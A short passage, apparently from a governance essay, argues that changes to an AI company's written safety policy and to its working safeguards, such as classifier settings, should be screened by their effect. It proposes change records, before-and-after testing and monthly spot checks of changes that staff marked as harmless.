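Screening should therefore depend on a change's effect, whatever the change is called. For a written policy, a marked-up copy that shows every edit helps a great deal. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries did not identify two of them. But a reader could not tell from the markings alone whether each change made the policy stronger or weaker.

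Changes to working safeguards are harder to compare, because a one-line edit to a classifier's settings can matter more than a complete rewrite. An automatic record of every change would at least prevent hidden edits, and tests before and after would show whether a change had strengthened or weakened the safeguard. Testing every change this way would be expensive, so a reviewer could instead test a few each month from those that staff had marked as harmless. If several turned out to have weakened a safeguard, the company would know that its screening had failed, and it could send all changes from the responsible team to full review until the results improved.
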